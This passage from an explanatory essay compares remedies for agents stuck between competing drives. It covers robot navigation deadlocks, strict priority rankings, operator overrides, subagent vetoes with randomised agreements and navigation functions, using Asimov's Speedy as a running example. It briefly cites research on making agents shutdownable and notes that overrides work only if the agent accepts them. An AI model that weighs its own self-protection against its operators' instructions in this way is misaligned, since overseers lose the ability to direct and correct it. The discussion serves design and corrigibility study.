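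*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) offers guarantees against both. The robots keep to their planned paths and change only their speed. If two robots are due to reach a crossing at the same moment, neither has a reason to go first. But if one falls slightly behind, it slows down, the other speeds up, and the gap widens. While a conflict is mild, each robot's tendency to return to its normal speed cancels this effect. As the conflict becomes urgent, the effect outweighs that tendency, and the robots settle into an order without exchanging messages.

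In 250 simulated runs with between 4 and 32 robots, every robot reached its goal without coming too close to another. All the comparison methods did worse. Six real robots also went through a shared crossing area twice, with starting positions that differed by at most 2.5 centimetres between runs. One robot went first in one run and last in the other, so which robot has to wait can depend on differences that nobody would consider a reason to make it wait.

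The guarantee holds only if every robot uses the same method and some small asymmetry breaks exact ties. It doesn't cover head-on meetings, such as two robots meeting in a narrow corridor, which a separate planner has to resolve by changing the paths.

### Strict priority

Under a strict ranking, the agent no longer adds its drives together, so there is no balance point where it can get stuck. If obedience ranks above self-protection, the agent that halted 10 metres from the danger walks all the way in, and if self-protection ranks first, it stays away.

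Strict priority neglects the lower-ranked drive, which counts only when the options tie on the higher one. Suppose a delivery robot ranks safety above prompt delivery. One route takes 20 minutes and carries a one-in-a-million risk of an accident. Another takes five hours and carries a risk of 0.99 in a million. The robot takes the slow route, and if staying in the depot carries no risk, it never leaves. Measured risks are almost never exactly equal, so delivery almost never affects its choice.

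A designer can fix this with a threshold, so that safety comes first only while the danger is above an acceptable level. The lower drive then has some influence, but the agent can start switching rapidly at the threshold. Suppose an agent retreats when the danger exceeds 1 and otherwise follows its order. In the original example, the danger is exactly 1 at 10 metres, so the agent advances past that point, retreats back across it and advances again. If it checks ten times a second, it may reverse several times a second, which engineers call chattering. It ends up stuck at the same distance as the agent that used a weighted sum.

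Hysteresis would make the reversals less frequent. If the agent kept retreating until it was 12 metres away and advanced at 1 metre per second, it would turn round about every two seconds, but it still wouldn't finish the errand. The designer could instead make the agent stop at the line, as a safety filter does, but then it would stand still instead of chattering. Sinhmar and colleagues note that such filters don't generally determine which robot should go first through a shared space, so several robots may all give way to one another.

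A ranking doesn't solve problems within a single rank either. The rescue robot that dithered between two others in danger had the same duty towards both, so ranking that duty first would have changed nothing. A lower-ranked rule could settle an exact tie between them, but not a near-tie that keeps reversing. A ranking also doesn't help a robot get out of a U-shaped obstacle. If avoiding collisions comes first and moving directly towards the goal comes second, the robot still stops at the back wall.

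### An override from outside

Someone outside the agent can break any kind of stalemate by temporarily choosing for it. An operator can tell an agent in a tie to go left, steer a robot out of a U-shaped obstacle, or order an agent past its balance point. Powell broke Speedy's stalemate by putting himself in danger.

An override lasts only as long as the outside influence, unless it also changes the situation. If an operator moves the robot to the mouth of the U and lets go, it will drive back in, but if the operator moves it to the far side of the wall, the goal's pull will draw it the rest of the way. Similarly, an agent that halts short of a danger will return to its balance point once the operator lets go, unless the errand is finished or someone has changed the weights.

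The method works only if someone notices the problem in time and the agent accepts the instruction. A loop detector can detect the problem automatically, but it may interrupt an agent that has a good reason to wait or repeat itself. An operator can also be wrong about what is blocking the agent, and an override strong enough to end a stalemate can also push a robot into real danger.

### Vetoes among subagents

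A designer could also drop the sum and let each drive veto any change that makes things worse for it. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* describes an agent of this kind as a committee of subagents. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, but both prefer either topping to plain cheese. Once the pizza has one of the toppings, the member who prefers it vetoes a swap to the other, so the committee keeps whichever topping it gets first.

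This differs from a tie. An agent indifferent between the two pizzas would swap one for the other if paid a penny, but the committee wouldn't, because a penny doesn't make up for the lost pepperoni. Wentworth argues that the committee isn't irrational, since no cycle of trades can leave it worse off. He shows that, for a finite set of options, a committee like this can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, including those with gaps where the agent prefers neither option.

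Vetoes would make Speedy's problem worse. Self-protection would veto every step towards the pool because it increases the danger, and obedience would veto every step away because it takes him farther from the selenium. A weighted sum held him at one distance from the pool, but vetoes would stop him wherever he first detected the gas. A committee that judges one step at a time also can't leave a local minimum if the way out begins with a step that makes things worse for any member.

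*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* defines lacking a preference between options as choosing randomly between them. An agent that chooses this way would give up what it has, but it might swap back at the next opportunity.

Four years after the first essay, Wentworth concluded that he had been wrong about the committee. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that its members can all do better by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. Two people, John and David, share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

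| Person | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

John and David receive random offers to replace their pizza and accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni.

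Suppose John and David, without an agreement, end up with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 30%. John agrees to give up his veto on some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to give up his on some swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They draw lots beforehand to decide which vetoes to give up, with the odds set so that each kind of swap happens an extra 10% of the time. Anchovy stays at 30%, mushroom falls to 30% and pepperoni rises to 40%. David's average rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and John's from 2.0 to 2.1.

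The lottery matters because one kind of offer may be more common than the other. If offers of pepperoni in place of anchovy came up twice as often, a promise to always accept them could leave David worse off overall. Giving up his veto only half the time would restore the balance.

The essay lists several weaknesses in its argument. The argument works only if John and David look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. If they also looked ahead when trading, John might accept anchovy because he expected an offer of pepperoni next, and they might not need the agreement. They also have to expect the same offers, or there may be no odds that suit them both. And the agreement has to be binding, because after the draw, whoever has given up a veto may want it back.

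Under an agreement of this kind, Speedy's self-protection could give way on some errands and his obedience on others, so that he would do some properly and refuse the rest. Both drives gain only if the errands vary, so that self-protection can give way where the danger is small and the order matters, and obedience where the reverse is true. If the only errand is the one at the pool, no such trade is possible.

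### The methods compared

The table includes four remedies from earlier sections. "Best state on the sum" means a balance point that no other state beats on the agent's own total.

| Method | Unstable tie | Local minimum | Best state on the sum | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Cures it quickly | Cures it if the barrier is low compared with the noise | No | Unsteady movement, even at the goal |
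| Virtual hill | Cures it if the agent has stopped | Cures it if there is a way round | No | Needs a test for being trapped and hand-set forces |
| Mutual inhibition | Speeds up the decision | No | Cures it between two goals, by changing the weights | Arbitrary choices, sometimes of the worse option |
| Strict priority | Only if a lower rank settles an exact tie | No | Cures it by removing the sum | Neglects lower drives, and thresholds can cause chattering |
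| Override from outside | Yes | Yes, if it takes the agent past the barrier | Yes, if it finishes the task or changes the weights | Needs a supervisor who is right and in time |
| Vetoes | No, if each swap makes one drive worse off | No | No, and they add more places to get stuck | Keeps the status quo |
| Vetoes with a randomised agreement | Can allow a swap that one drive would veto | Only if the agreement covers the steps that make things worse | Only if each drive has something to trade | Needs shared expectations and a binding agreement |
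| Hysteresis | Prevents reversals after a choice | No | No | Slower response to emergencies |
| Navigation function | No, because saddle points remain | Yes | Yes, by making the goal the lowest point | Needs a full map in advance |
| Corrected value learning | No | Only if faulty forecasts created it | Only if faulty forecasts created it | Learners may need the full state of the world |
| Loop detector | Detects repeated reversals | Detects repeated actions | Detects repeated actions | False alarms, and it still needs something better to do |
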